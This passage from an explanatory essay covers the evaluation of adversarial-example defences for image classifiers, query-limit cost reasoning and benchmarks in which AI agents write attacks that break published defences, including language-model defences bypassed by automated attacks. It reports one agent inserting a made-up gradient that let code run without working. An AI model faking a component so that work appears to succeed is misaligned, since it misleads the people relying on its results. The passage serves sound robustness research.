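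A company that runs an image classifier as a paid service has a different aim. Because it controls how many answers it returns and charges for each, it may be satisfied if an attack costs more than it earns the attacker. Defences such as AAA and Random Logit Scaling are tested under query limits for this reason. Security engineers apply the same logic to passwords, using deliberately slow calculations so that each guess takes an attacker longer.

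The comparison also shows what a query defence has to establish. A slow password calculation is useful because nobody knows a quick way round it. With a masking defence, one insight may remove the whole extra cost, as happens when an attacker inverts the Dashed Line Defense. If learning the design takes F queries and each of N images then takes q, the total is

F + Nq.

A defence that raises only F, the number of queries needed once to find its settings, offers little protection against an attacker with many images. If F is 1,000, an attacker with 1,000 images needs an average of one extra query per image. There is a stronger case for a defence that raises q, the number of queries needed for each image, under the best adaptive attack anyone can devise.

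Even then, the query limit has to hold in practice, and an attacker with several accounts can exceed a per-account limit. A useful evaluation would therefore plot the success rate against the number of queries, with and without the defence, and continue well past the stated limit. The reader can then see how many extra queries the defence forces the attacker to make and whether the attack eventually succeeds. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for automated attacks. They set no limit on the attacker's resources but ask researchers to report the resources each attack used.

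### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they studied. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the usual practice at the time, in which a person wrote attack code for a particular defence and the code then did the searching far better than a person could. Working out which code to write had not yet been automated.

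In 2021, Yao and colleagues partly automated the design of attacks for a particular defence, using a program that searches combinations of attacks, losses and settings from a prepared list. Pintor and colleagues note that it outperformed AutoAttack by some margin but needed much more computing. The program can invert a defence's formula only if someone has added that option to the list.

Language models can in principle test a defence by reading its code and writing a new attack. The benchmark by Carlini and colleagues tests whether they succeed. It contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of the images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original value.

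The agent works in four steps: it runs the defended model on an image, makes the model differentiable, tries a one-step attack, and extends that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model for published defences in the first version of the study, the agent completed these steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, respectively. When it got a model to run but couldn't get gradients, the cause was almost always a component with no straightforward differentiable version. In one case the agent supplied a made-up gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which let the code run but gave the attack no useful direction. When a multi-step attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the remedy.

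Stronger models soon did better. In a later version of the study, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and that several agents together broke 37%. Together, the agents broke 87% of the simplified defences. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty came from messy research code. In the first version, for example, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library. Carlini and colleagues caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't conclusively refute it, because some of the implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

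Those results date from 2025, and AI agents have improved a lot since, so they are best read as a minimum. The 2026 evidence comes from language models, not image classifiers. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents working without human help invented white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated adaptive attack got past four of five defences that had held off a fixed set of attacks.

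*Claudini* proposes that automated research of this kind should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. Designers of image defences can probably afford it, since the first agents in the study by Carlini and colleagues cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. An agent's failure to break a defence would still be weak evidence of robustness, but designers could at least find the easier breaks before publishing.
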